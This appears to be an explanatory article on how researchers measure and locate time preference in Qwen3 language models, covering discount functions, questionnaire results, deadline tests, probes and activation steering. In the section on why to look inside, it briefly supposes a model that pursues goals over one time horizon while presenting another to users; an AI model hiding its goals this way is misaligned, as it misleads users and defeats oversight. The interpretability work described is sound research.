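# Finding and testing time preference inside neural networks

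## Time preference, activations and the difference between reading and changing them

Time preference is the degree to which an outcome counts for less, or occasionally more, because it comes later. Economists and psychologists study it through intertemporal choices, in which the options differ in reward and delay. A typical example is choosing between 100 dollars now (the smaller-sooner option) and 150 dollars in a year (the larger-later option).

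Large language models also answer such questions, and two studies from 2026 look for the source of the answers in the networks' activations, the numbers a network computes while processing text. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, worked mainly on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, worked on Qwen3-32B. Both models belong to the Qwen3 family from the Chinese company Alibaba, and they have roughly 4 billion and 32 billion parameters. The two studies are not fully independent, because Justin Shenk is an author of both and Avigya Paudel, an author of the first, helped curate the data for the second.

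### Two discount functions

Someone who chooses 100 dollars today over 150 dollars in a year would probably wait for some larger sum. The indifference point is the delayed amount at which a person is equally likely to wait or to take the money now. If a person values 173 dollars in a year the same as 100 dollars today, their indifference point for that delay is 173 dollars. Indifference points at several delays show how quickly money loses value as the delay grows.

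A discount function puts this into a formula. Let A be the amount, D the delay in days and V the worth of the delayed reward today. The two standard forms are:

- exponential: V = A · e^(−kD)
- hyperbolic: V = A / (1 + kD)

In both formulas, k sets the steepness of discounting, and a higher k means less patience. The same value of k implies different discounting in each formula, and "discount rate k" in the psychological literature usually refers to the hyperbolic one. Both formulas also use dollar amounts as a measure of how useful the money is, which *Individual Differences in Intertemporal Choice* (Keidel, Rramani and colleagues, 2021) notes is a common assumption in experiments.

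Economists adopted the exponential form after Paul Samuelson proposed it in 1937. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) attributes the form's success to its simplicity and its similarity to compound interest, rather than to evidence that people discount this way. Samuelson called the assumption "completely arbitrary".

The two functions differ when both options are delayed by the same additional time, d. Exponential discounting multiplies both values by e^(−kd), so the ratio between them stays at 1.5 · e^(−365k) for any d, and the preferred option never changes. Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Time Preferences*, show that, conversely, the discount function must be exponential if the weight of an outcome depends only on how far off it is and choices never change as the dates come closer.

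Under hyperbolic discounting the ratio is 1.5 · (1 + kd) / (1 + k(d + 365)). As d grows, the fraction approaches 1 and the ratio approaches 1.5, so the larger reward eventually becomes worth more than the smaller one. The table compares two choosers who both value 150 dollars in a year at about 87 dollars today.

| Wait added to both options | Exponential (k = 0.0015): value of the 100 / of the 150 | Hyperbolic (k = 0.002): value of the 100 / of the 150 |
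|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 / 86.8 | 100.0 / 86.7 |
| 1 year | 57.8 / 50.2 | 57.8 / 61.0 |
| 5 years | 6.5 / 5.6 | 21.5 / 27.9 |

The exponential chooser takes the 100 dollars in every row. The hyperbolic chooser shows a preference reversal, taking the 100 dollars when it is available today but preferring to wait when both options are more than 230 days away.

In the experiment reported in *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward*, 34 of 36 people reversed in this way, switching from the larger, later reward to the smaller, earlier one as the delays to both shrank. There is weaker evidence that people make a patient plan and then break it when the day comes. *Four days later in Cincinnati* describes two tests that gave the same people the choice several weeks ahead and again immediately before the earlier payment. Shifts towards patience were as common as shifts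 towards impatience. For a language model that starts each conversation afresh, only the first kind of test is straightforward, because the experimenter varies the delays in the prompt and no time has to pass between choices.

A reversal does not show what caused it. *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* notes that even the exponential formula can fit reversals if the smaller-sooner reward gets a higher k than the larger-later one. Berns, Laibson and Loewenstein (2007), in *Intertemporal Choice*, list causes that need no special discount function, such as hunger or the sight of the reward. Newall and Peacey (2026), in *It will be worth it, in the end*, offer a theoretical model in which people discount consistently but imagine the future only up to some limit and ignore the rest. Their model also produces reversals, given a further assumption about how much attention looking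 ahead takes.

Single choices are ambiguous too. Frederick and colleagues reserve "time preference" for a preference for having the benefit itself sooner, and use "time discounting" for every reason to care less about a later outcome, including the chance that it never arrives. A person who doubts that the 150 dollars will be paid discounts them without being impatient. Interest rates also affect the choice, because anyone who can borrow 100 dollars at less than 50 per cent a year does better to accept the 150, spend the loan now and repay it later, however impatient they are. Cohen and colleagues regard choices between sums of money as an imperfect measure of time preference for reasons like these. A language model could likewise pick the 150 dollars because it calculated a 50 per cent return.

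Delay is also different from the time horizon, which is the future moment by which outcomes are to be judged. If a user needs the money within six months, 150 dollars in a year is worth nothing for that purpose, whatever the value of k. Rios-Sialer and colleagues call it incoherent to choose an option that cannot deliver before the stated deadline. A model might handle delays sensibly and still fail this test, or pass it and handle delays badly.

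### Why look inside

Researchers can learn a good deal about a model's time preference from its choices, and they can fit a discount rate to its answers without looking at its activations. There are two reasons to study the activations as well.

One reason to look for time preference inside a network is practical. Mráz and Shenk point out that advice on finance, health, education or policy often weighs a near-term action against a delayed result, so a model's advice reflects some time preference whether or not anyone chose it. If that preference corresponds to something identifiable in the network, developers could measure it there and perhaps adjust it.

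The other concerns trust. A model that pursued goals over one horizon while presenting another to its users would be hard to detect from its outputs alone, as Mráz and Shenk also argue, though neither study claims to have found such a model. Economists distrust what people say they prefer and watch what they choose instead. But when a chatbot answers a question about imaginary money, its statement and its choice are the same text, so researchers have no action with real consequences to check the answer against.

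### From the prompt to the answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. It first gives each token a vector, which is a list of typically a few thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 64 in Qwen3-32B.

Each layer has two main parts. Attention brings information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. The MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small neural network, then processes the vector at each position separately. Each part adds its output to this vector, called the residual stream, rather than replacing it, so the residual stream at any layer is the sum of the original token's vector and the outputs of all earlier parts.

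A model might be prompted to choose between option A, 100 dollars now, and option B, 150 dollars in a year, by answering with a letter. The vector at the last position before the answer initially contains no information about the amounts or dates. Attention has to move that information there, directly or through positions in between. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at this position into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

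The logit difference, the score for A minus the score for B, summarizes the choice in one number. A difference of 2 makes A about 7.4 times as probable as B, and a difference of zero makes them equally probable. If the model has no bias toward either letter, its indifference point is the delayed amount at which the difference is zero.

Training fixes a model's weights, which are then the same for every prompt. The model computes its activations, including the residual stream, anew each time it runs. Changing an activation therefore affects only that run and leaves the weights unchanged.

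All of this requires access to the activations. Outsiders have it only for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download and run. Commercial services return text and sometimes probabilities, but not activations. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave an investment questionnaire to 30 models, but could compare the Claude and Gemini models only by their answers. The evidence from activations therefore comes from fairly small models. It also comes from models that answer without first writing out their reasoning. Rios-Sialer and colleagues chose such a model partly because a fixed prompt keeps token positions aligned across runs, which makes activations easier to compare and exchange.

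### A property as a direction

An activation is a vector of several thousand numbers, none of which is labeled "delay". Researchers therefore look for a direction, a fixed vector such that an activation's position along it shows how much of some property is present. The arithmetic is easiest to follow with a residual stream of only two numbers.

Suppose the average activation is (1, 2) over many short-term answers and (4, 6) over many long-term answers. The difference between the averages is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by the length gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). We read a new activation, such as (2, 3), by projecting it onto this direction, which means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results: 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6. The short-term average projects to 2.2 and the long-term average to 7.2. The midpoint is 4.7, so the new activation falls on the short-term side.

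The same vector can also be used to change the activation. Adding three times this vector to (2, 3) gives (3.8, 5.4), which projects to 6.6, well on the long-term side. Doing this in a real model is called steering. The vector is added while the network runs, and the later layers work with the changed activation.

The toy case also shows how a direction can mislead. Suppose the first of the two numbers increases with the size of the reward. Moving three units along the short-long direction raises that number by 1.8, so the step towards "long-term" is also a step towards "bigger reward". If the choice then changes, either could be the cause. Mráz and Shenk, who also build their direction from a difference of averages, warn of a related problem in their data. Long-term answers tend to be more abstract and less urgent than short-term ones, and the difference of averages includes those differences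 too.

A short-long direction separates short-term from long-term answers, whatever else it may encode. A temporal-value direction would have to encode how delay changes the value of a reward. For example, 150 dollars in a year would sit at a different point along it from 150 dollars in a week, and that difference would have to affect the model's choice. Sorting answers correctly does not establish this much stronger claim.

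A property can lie along a curve in activation space rather than a straight line. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that time horizons from seconds to centuries form ordered clusters on such a curve. A straight direction can follow a short stretch of the curve fairly well, but a large step in that direction may leave the curve.

### Reading, changing and normal use

Researchers in this field often conflate three findings: that a property can be read from a model's activations, that changing those activations changes the output, and that the model normally uses the property to decide. The first two can each be true while the third is false.

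In the two-number model, the later layers could choose between the options using only the first number, while the second number holds a perfect copy of the delay. A probe, which is a simple classifier or regression trained on activations, would then recover the delay from the second number without error, but changing that number would not affect the choice.

Suppose the first number tracks how urgent the user's wording sounds, so it hardly varies across plainly worded questions about money. An experimenter who raises it by hand can make the model take the 100 dollars every time, including on new questions. But the number does not change when the delay changes, so it plays no part in the model's ordinary response to a longer delay. The experimenter can control the choice but still hasn't learned how the model normally makes it.

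A network normally uses a direction to make these choices only if the activation along it varies with the delay on ordinary prompts and that variation affects the choice. One test takes two prompts that differ only in the delay, copies the part of the activation along that direction from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes accordingly. This is activation patching limited to one direction. A second test holds that part fixed while the delay changes, which should weaken the effect of delay on the answer. A failure of this second test is harder to interpret, since a network may carry the same information by two routes and manage with either one.

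Research on the brain faces the same problem. Berns and colleagues describe a scanning study in which the relative activity of two brain systems predicted whether people would take an immediate payment or wait. They caution that the data were purely correlational, so they could not show what caused the choice. In a neural network, a researcher can instead set any activation to any value and rerun the same prompt.

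Both Qwen3 studies distinguish, at least in part, between reading activations and changing them. Mráz and Shenk treat a probe's accuracy as evidence only that the contrast between their short-term and long-term answers can be read from the activations, and they base their causal claims on interventions. Rios-Sialer and colleagues compare methods and find that their probes were most accurate at layer 26, while steering worked best at layers 19 to 22. One possible explanation is that much of the decision has already been made by layer 26, so the activations there still record it but have less influence over it. If so, a researcher who chose a layer by probe accuracy alone would intervene too late.

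## Measuring the model's choices before looking inside

Researchers need to measure the model's choices first because all of these tests assume that its answer depends on the delay. If a longer delay leaves the answer unchanged, copying activations between a short-delay run and a long-delay run will not reveal how the model handles delay.

Unstable choices can also lead the search to the wrong property. Suppose a model always picks the first option, and the experimenter lists the long-term option first in half of the prompts. If the experimenter groups the activations by the model's choice, the two groups differ only in which option came first. The difference between their averages therefore encodes the order of the options, even though it looks like a short-long direction and may predict the choices very well. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that the model they studied almost always picks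 the first option when the prompt sets a deadline of one to five years.

### Four ways to find the indifference point

The Monetary Choice Questionnaire, often called the Kirby questionnaire after its first author, is a short test developed for people. Each of its 27 items offers a smaller sum S now or a larger sum L after a delay of D days. Setting the two values equal in the hyperbolic formula gives S = L / (1 + kD), and solving for k gives the discount rate at which someone would be indifferent:

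k = (L/S − 1) / D

For a choice between 54 dollars now and 55 dollars in 117 days, L/S − 1 is about 0.0185, and dividing by 117 gives a k of about 0.00016. Anyone with a higher k takes the 54 dollars, so choosing the 55 dollars indicates extreme patience. Another item offers 31 dollars now or 85 dollars in a week, which gives a k of about 0.25. Only a very impatient person would turn down the 85 dollars.

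To score the questionnaire, researchers test candidate values for k, each lying between the indifference values of neighboring items. They assign the person the value that predicts the most of the 27 answers. The person's consistency is the share of answers that this value predicts.

Binary search gives a more precise answer for each item. Rios-Sialer and colleagues kept the immediate sum and the delay fixed and searched for the delayed sum at which the model's answer changes, up to 20 times the immediate sum (1,080 dollars for 54 dollars now). The search tries the middle of the range, keeps the half in which the switch should lie, and repeats. In this example, ten halvings narrow the range to about a dollar.

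Binary search works only if the model switches once, from the immediate money to the delayed money, as the delayed amount rises. A model might take the immediate money when the delayed amount is 300 dollars, the delayed money at 500, and the immediate money again at 800. Binary search would still give one indifference point, because it never goes back to the half of the range it has discarded.

A logistic fit uses answers at many amounts and allows for noise. For one delay, it models the probability of choosing the later sum L over the sooner sum S as σ(a + b · ln(L/S)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The indifference point is where the expression in brackets equals zero, at L/S = e^(−a/b). With a = −2 and b = 3, this ratio is about 1.95. Repeating the fit at each delay produces a discount curve without assuming an exponential or hyperbolic shape.

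The slope b is also worth reporting, because if it is close to zero, the amount hardly affects the answer and the indifference point means little. If the model switches abruptly from one option to the other, with no mixed choices in between, b has no finite best-fit value. Researchers with access to the logits can avoid that problem by fitting the logit difference directly.

Mráz and Shenk use a fourth method, the area-equivalent indifference multiplier. It estimates the ratio of delayed to immediate money at which the model is indifferent between the two for a given delay. They designed it for ratios that are few and unevenly spaced (theirs are 1, 1.01, 1.1, 1.5, 2, 5, 10 and 100) and for answers that do not always change in an orderly way as the ratio rises.

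The calculation places these ratios on a logarithmic scale and divides the scale into bins, with boundaries halfway between neighboring ratios. Let wᵢ be the width of a bin and qᵢ the share of answers at that ratio that favor the immediate money. The multiplier m* is then given by:

ln m* = ln m_min + Σ wᵢ qᵢ

Here m_min is the smallest ratio tested, which is 1. Suppose the model takes the money now at every ratio up to 2 and chooses the later sum at every ratio from 5 upward. The bins for ratios up to 2 then count fully, and the others don't count. The bins that count run from ln 1 = 0 to the midpoint between ln 2 and ln 5, so the multiplier is √(2 × 5), or about 3.16.

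An irregular answer changes the result more when its bin is wider. If the same model also took the immediate money at a ratio of 10, the multiplier would rise from 3.16 to about 14.1, because that bin runs from about 7.1 to 31.6. An irregular answer at a ratio of 1.1 would lower it only to about 2.6. Each qᵢ averages eight prompts with different dollar amounts, which limits the effect of any single answer.

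Mráz and Shenk put 768 questions to Qwen3-32B, one for each combination of the eight ratios, 12 delays from one hour to ten years, and eight scales of dollar amounts. In each prompt, a user asked which offer to take. The geometric mean of the multiplier over the 12 delays was 2.67 when the model always produced its most probable next token, and 3.22 when the researchers sampled its answers with some randomness.

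These averages are not discount rates, because the rate implied by a ratio depends on the delay. A ratio of 2.67 implies a k of 1.67 for a delay of one day, but only about 0.0005 for ten years. Comparing the model with people on the Kirby questionnaire would require the multiplier at each delay. Even then, the tasks would differ, because the model is asked to advise a user, while Kirby respondents make the choice themselves.

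### How patient are the Qwen3 models?

Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave the Kirby questionnaire to Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which are related to but different from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model whose activations they studied. Each model answered "now" or "later" under two personas. The default persona was a 35-year-old with a stable job and average finances. The other, modeled on the patients in the original Kirby study, was a 36-year-old in treatment after using heroin for about eight years.

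| Respondent | k from questionnaire | Consistency | Items with a switch in binary search | Median k at the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, default persona | 0.0025 | 89% | 26 of 27 | 0.018 |
| Qwen3-4B, heroin persona | 0.0041 | 85% | 24 of 27 | 0.033 |
| Qwen3-8B, default persona | 0.0016 | 93% | 8 of 27 | 0.057 |
| Qwen3-8B, heroin persona | 0.0025 | 89% | 9 of 27 | 0.002 |
| Human controls | 0.013 | 96% | – | – |
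| Heroin patients | 0.025 | 94% | – | – |

On the questionnaire, the models look much more patient than people. The paper reports discount rates three to eight times lower than those of human controls. With the default persona, the rate is 5.2 times lower for Qwen3-4B and 8.1 times lower for Qwen3-8B. The low end of the range appears to come from Qwen3-4B's heroin persona, whose rate is 3.2 times lower than the controls', but this compares a simulated heroin user with people who do not use heroin. Compared with the heroin patients, the persona's rate is 6.1 times lower for Qwen3-4B and 10 times lower for Qwen3-8B.

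The heroin persona raised k by a factor of about 1.6 in both models, compared with a factor of about 1.9 between the two human groups. The change was in the expected direction and of a plausible size. The default condition also used a persona, an employed adult, so its k may differ from what the model would produce without any role.

With the binary search, however, Qwen3-4B's median k under the default persona was 0.018, higher than the human controls' 0.013. Whether this model is more patient than people therefore depends on the scoring method.

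One possible explanation is that the model's choices require a similar premium whatever the delay. A 50 per cent premium implies a k of 0.07 for a wait of 7 days, but only 0.004 for 117 days. A single k would then describe the model badly, and different ways of averaging k would give different values.

The two methods also disagree about the effect of the heroin persona on Qwen3-8B. In the questionnaire, k rises from 0.0016 to 0.0025, while in the binary search the median falls from 0.057 to 0.002. Those medians come from only eight and nine items, not necessarily the same ones, so they are weak evidence of a real fall. Still, they show that the persona effect is less certain than the questionnaire alone suggests.

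Rios-Sialer and colleagues then had the models generate brief reasoning before answering (chain of thought). In Qwen3-4B, the number of items with a switch fell from 26 to 10 with the default persona and from 24 to 3 with the heroin persona. The model's reasoning repeatedly included the argument that immediate money is useful, and the model rejected very large delayed sums. In one case, it chose 31 dollars today over 620 dollars in a week. When the delayed offer was 85 dollars, its reasoning had included inflation as a reason not to wait.

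Reasoning had the opposite effect on Qwen3-8B, raising the number of switches from 8 to 12 and from 9 to 13. With the heroin persona, this model chose the later sum on 22 of the 27 original items, often with the explanation that waiting would help with recovery. On one item, it chose to wait 117 days for the same 54 dollars it could have had immediately.

This result also raises a problem with the switch counts. Rios-Sialer and colleagues interpret a missing switch as a refusal to wait even for 20 times the money. Qwen3-8B with reasoning and the heroin persona had no switch on 14 items, yet chose the later sum on 22 of the original 27, so at least nine items must be in both groups. On each of them, the model either accepted a delayed sum and then rejected a larger one, or chose to wait at every amount tested. In the second case, a missing switch would indicate extreme patience rather than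 impatience.

The model's written reasoning does not reliably explain its choices. With the heroin persona, Qwen3-4B preferred 47 dollars today to 924 dollars in 160 days, but chose the delayed sum when it rose to 925 dollars. Its reasoning was almost identical in both cases and supported only taking the money today.

### Results from other models and tests

A Kirby score assumes that answers follow a hyperbolic curve, an assumption researchers can test. GPT-4o's choices fit a hyperbolic curve closely and an exponential one poorly. Across a range of language models, the hyperbolic formula fits better as models get larger, while the exponential formula fits worse. This comparison excluded models whose answers did not produce a consistent discount curve, so its main result applies only to the remaining models and provides little evidence of how common stable discounting is among language models.

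Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, fitted the effects of delay and reward together. Let d be the delay and r the premium, meaning the extra money as a fraction of the sooner sum. Their formula for the probability of choosing the later sum is:

P(later) = σ(b₀ + b_d · d + b_p · r)

The model is indifferent between the earlier and later options when the premium r equals −(b₀ + b_d · d) / b_p, where d is the delay. Normally b_d is negative, because a longer delay makes the later option less attractive, and b_p is positive, because a higher premium makes it more attractive. The premium needed for indifference then rises with the delay.

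With reasoning enabled, Qwen3-4B required less compensation for longer waits. The larger Qwen3-8B required more, as expected, although it discounted only weakly over short delays. Qwen3-4B's slope runs in the wrong direction, but that doesn't show that its answers move back and forth as the delay grows. This formula could not detect such reversals because it only allows the probability to rise or fall steadily with each variable.

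Tak and colleagues also asked models to choose between each pair of options twice, such as 100 dollars today or 105 dollars tomorrow, and swapped the order of the options the second time. If a model changed its choice, they counted this as a violation of completeness, the requirement that a chooser can make a definite comparison between any two options. Models that reasoned before answering were consistently more coherent on this and three other tests of rational choice, and the researchers then estimated preferences only for those models.

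The choices measured in the two main Qwen3 studies may be less reliable because the models answered without written reasoning. The results for Qwen3-4B show that turning reasoning on does not fully solve this problem.

Another useful test is whether a model's choices respond to direct instructions. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models lists of eight questions, each offering a choice between a sooner and a later payment. The models had to return only the number of the question where they would first switch to the later payment.

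The researchers used this answer to calculate a discount factor, the fraction of its value that a payment keeps when delayed. If 20 cents in four weeks is worth 19 cents now, the factor is 0.95. Unlike k, the discount factor rises with patience.

They then compared each model's average discount factor under prompts to be future-oriented and prompts to be present-oriented. The largest possible difference was 0.33, between factors of 0.95 and 0.62. Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini came close. Some models, including GPT-4o, became less patient when told to focus on the future. The two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 235 billion parameters, did not respond well to these instructions either.

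Grok-3 and one of Google's Gemma models gave the same answer in every trial. They would pass any test of stability, even though their answers never changed with the question. A useful measure has to stay the same when irrelevant details change, but it also has to change when relevant ones do.

The format of the test may also explain some of the failures. To return a single switch point, a model has to evaluate all eight choices without writing them down, which may favor models that reason before answering. A single number also hides any inconsistency among the eight choices.

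### Choosing under a deadline

The largest behavioral test in Rios-Sialer and colleagues concerns time horizon rather than discounting. Models chose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000). Some prompts had no deadline, while others asked for the option with the greatest benefit within a set period, from one month to 50 years.

The researchers combined these ten time conditions and three rewards with two orders of the options, two styles of label and eight descriptions of the situation. This produced 960 prompts per model, or 28,800 across 30 models. The most informative deadlines are one, two and five years, because only the six-month option can deliver its reward in time. Coherence is the share of prompts with these deadlines on which the model chooses that option.

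In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of answers in which the model chooses the ten-year option. The second is order stability, the percentage of prompt pairs in which the model makes the same choice when the order of the options is reversed.

| Deadline | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Qwen3-4B | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 / 92 | 99 / 98 | 94 / 92 | 88 / 92 |
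| 6 months | 0 / 100 | 14 / 73 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| 1 year | 47 / 6 | 55 / 23 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| 2 years | 50 / 0 | 82 / 65 | 0 / 100 | 1 / 98 |
| 5 years | 53 / 6 | 92 / 83 | 0 / 100 | 3 / 94 |
| 10 years | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| 50 years | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 97 / 98 | 82 / 73 |

Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose an option that could not pay out before the deadline in 47 to 53 per cent of cases. This reflected the order of the options rather than indecision. With a two-year deadline, swapping the order changed the model's choice in every pair. Rios-Sialer and colleagues compared the answers with eight simple decision rules and found that this model mostly followed "choose the option listed first". The size of the reward and the style of the labels had almost no effect.

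The model was also unstable with a one-month deadline, making the same choice in only 31 per cent of pairs when the order of the options was swapped. The paper's figures therefore do not support its summary, which describes the model as order-stable at deadlines under six months. Neither option can pay out within a month, so the one-month deadline has no correct answer.

Qwen3-4B failed differently. Its preference for the ten-year option rose smoothly as the deadline got longer, which suggests that it responded to the length of time. But with a two-year deadline, it still chose this option in 82 per cent of cases, even though the option could not pay out until eight years after the deadline.

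Only commercial models reached 95 to 100 per cent coherence: the three Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and o3. Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the Claude models succeeded by applying a simple cutoff, choosing the earlier payment for every deadline under ten years, rather than by reasoning about delivery.

The experiment cannot distinguish between those explanations at the deadlines it uses to measure coherence. The larger payment always arrived after exactly ten years, so a model that reasoned perfectly would show the same cutoff. Even the rule "choose the payment date closest to the deadline" gives the right answer at one, two and five years. Varying the payment dates would help. For example, if the larger payment arrived in three years, a model that understood the deadline should accept it when the user has five years.

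The evidence for a simple cutoff is stronger for the smaller Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. With deadlines of 20 and 50 years, both payments arrive in time, and these two models began choosing by the order of the options. Claude Opus 4.7's choices remained stable at those deadlines, so this argument does not apply to it.

When prompts gave no deadline, Claude Haiku 4.5's choices depended heavily on the order of the options. It chose the ten-year option every time when that option came second, but only 23 per cent of the time when it came first. The average of 62 per cent could be mistaken for a mild preference for the long term. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 did have a stable long-term preference without a deadline, choosing the ten-year option at least 92 per cent of the time in either order.

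Even this stable preference shows little about how the model weighs money against time. The model chose the ten-year option in 94, 100 and 94 per cent of cases when the larger reward was 100,000, 300,000 and 500,000 dollars respectively. The smallest of these rewards already amounts to a return of about 18 per cent a year over the additional nine and a half years. Because the model chose the long-term option nearly every time, a larger reward could have little effect. Finding an indifference point would require smaller premiums.

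### When to go ahead

Before looking for a temporal-value direction, researchers should check the model's choices on the same kind of prompt that they plan to use for the activations. A reasonable check has three parts:

- Raising the delayed amount should make the model more likely to wait, and lengthening the delay should make it less likely. Researchers should test this across the whole range, since a binary search or a single fitted slope can hide reversals.
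- Swapping the options or rewording the question should rarely change the choice. Rios-Sialer and colleagues use 90 per cent as their threshold for coherence, which would also be a sensible minimum for order stability.
- A discounting model should predict new answers better than simple rules such as "take the larger number", "always take the money now" or "choose the first option". Researchers should fit k on some items and test it on others, because choosing the best of many values for k will make the fit look better than it is.

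The third part matters because a model can score high on consistency by nearly always giving the same answer. Qwen3-8B chose the later sum on 22 of 27 items when it reasoned with the heroin persona, so the rule "always wait" predicts 81 per cent of those answers without using the delay.

By these standards, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 is unsuitable for studying deadlines of one to five years unless researchers separate out the effect of option order. Its choices at six months and ten years are stable enough to study, but because they concern whether a payment meets a deadline, they would not by themselves show how the model discounts money.

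Qwen3-32B is a better candidate for studying monetary choices. A model that always took the larger number would choose the delayed sum at seven of the eight ratios, or at least 87.5 per cent of the time, but Qwen3-32B chose it only 54.7 per cent of the time. However, Mráz and Shenk note that its choices can reverse locally as the ratio increases. Their monetary prompt also always mentions the immediate offer first, so it is unclear whether the order affects the model's choices. Repeating the 768 unsteered questions with the delayed offer first would settle that before any work on the activations begins.

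## Finding directions for short and long, for delay and for reward size

To find a direction in a model's activations, researchers need texts that differ in the property they are looking for. Both Qwen3 studies used questions with one short-term and one long-term answer. In the explicit sets, the answers contain time expressions such as "this quarter" and "in 20 years". In the implicit sets, the answers differ only in content. For example, the short-term answer might be to contain the damage and the long-term one to redesign the system.

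The researchers supplied one answer at a time, recorded the model's activations, and labeled them by that answer. Because the model was not choosing between the answers, a direction found this way is a short-long direction and may be unrelated to which option the model would choose.

### Which tokens to record

A model produces one vector per token at every layer. Rios-Sialer and colleagues first recorded the vector at the last token of the whole prompt. Chat models surround each message with fixed markers, so this token was the same line break in every prompt, and any information it held about the rest of the prompt had come through attention. When the researchers switched to the last token of the answer, the best probe accuracy rose from about 93 to 99.2 per cent, and the distance between the average short-term and long-term activations grew from 2.62 to 30.30.

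A probe reached 93 per cent accuracy at the line break, so the activations there already carried much of the distinction, although the paper describes the earlier vector as essentially noise. Activations probably vary less at a token that never changes, which would make the distance between averages smaller there. The distance alone therefore does not show which position gives the better direction.

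Mráz and Shenk instead averaged the vectors over all the tokens of the answer. They expected this average to suit steering better, because they steer the model at every token it generates. Averaging also reduces the influence of the final word, which in an explicit answer may be "days" or "years". But the average includes tokens that come before the answer's time scale is clear, as in "What position we want in 10 years", where the time expression comes at the end.

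Neither method is suitable for predicting a choice the model has not yet made. To predict one, researchers have to record activations at a position before the answer starts.

### Difference of means

The simplest direction is the difference between the two average activations:

d = μ_long − μ_short

Each question contributes one answer to each average, so whatever the two answers share, such as the topic, cancels out. Anything that consistently differs between long-term and short-term answers remains, whether or not it concerns time.

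Suppose each activation has only two numbers. The first mainly reflects the topic, which is medicine in questions 1 and 2 and finance in questions 3 and 4. The second mainly reflects whether the answer is short-term or long-term.

| Question | Short-term answer | Long-term answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6, 2) | (8, 6) |
| 2 | (6, 4) | (8, 8) |
| 3 | (14, 2) | (16, 6) |
| 4 | (14, 4) | (16, 8) |

The averages are (10, 3) and (12, 7), so d = (2, 4). Projecting the answers onto d, without first scaling it to length 1, gives scores of 20, 28, 36 and 44 for the short-term answers and 40, 48, 56 and 64 for the long-term ones. The midpoint between the averages scores 42. Using that score as the threshold misclassifies two of the eight answers, so the accuracy is 75 per cent.

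The errors come from the first number, which differs by only 2 between short-term and long-term answers but by 8 between topics. The difference of means doesn't account for the variation between topics.

### Whitening and logistic regression

Whitening rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. In this example, it has the same effect as dividing each component of d by the variance of the corresponding number among answers of the same kind. The variances are 16 and 1, which gives (0.125, 4). The highest short-term score is then 17.75 and the lowest long-term score is 25, so the direction classifies every answer correctly.

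Real activations contain thousands of numbers that vary together, and researchers have to estimate how they do so from a limited sample. Mráz and Shenk had 800 training examples, fewer than the numbers in each vector. The covariance matrix Σ, which records how the numbers vary together, then has no inverse, and whitening needs one. They solved this by adding a small constant to the diagonal:

Σ_reg = Σ + 0.01 · σ̄² · I

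Here σ̄² is the average variance and I is the identity matrix.

Logistic regression models the probability that an answer x is long-term as σ(w · x + b) and fits the weights w and the constant b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. A penalty on large weights limits overfitting.

The weights that classify best can be a poor direction to add to the activations. Suppose one number in the activations equals time plus topic, and another equals topic alone. Logistic regression can recover time by subtracting the second number from the first, so it gives a large negative weight to a number that contains no information about time. Adding these weights to an activation would therefore change the topic as well. The difference of means would not change the second number, because its average is the same for both kinds of answer.

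Mráz and Shenk therefore steer with the plain difference of means, although other methods classified more accurately. Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe their steering vector in two ways. Their formula is a difference of means at layer 26, but elsewhere they say the vector comes from the weights of the logistic probe. These vectors generally differ, so anyone repeating the experiment would need to know which one they used.

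### What the probes read in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507

Rios-Sialer and colleagues trained a separate logistic probe at each of the model's 36 layers, using 300 implicit questions. The training set held 80 per cent of the questions, which gave only 480 answers, while each vector has 2,560 numbers. With so few examples, a linear classifier can fit almost any set of labels perfectly, so only its accuracy on new answers is informative. They kept both answers to each question on the same side of the split, so that the probe was never tested on a question it had seen in training.

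Accuracy was about 80 per cent at layer 0, passed 95 per cent around layer 17 and peaked at 99.2 per cent (119 of 120 test answers) at layer 26. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that peak runs from about 95 to almost 100 per cent, so layer 26 may be no better than its neighbors. The peak figure is also slightly optimistic because it is the best of 36 layers scored on the same test answers.

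The 80 per cent accuracy at layer 0 is more informative, because it suggests that individual words are enough to make much of the distinction between short-term and long-term answers. At that layer, the vector at the last token contains that token's identity and whatever one round of attention has collected from earlier words, so the network has had little opportunity to combine the words into an overall meaning. The implicit answers contain no time expressions, but "firefighting and troubleshooting" sounds short-term and "culture-building and capability development" sounds long-term.

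The rise to 99.2 per cent might occur because later layers represent time scale more abstractly, or only because attention has moved information from more of these telltale words to the last token.

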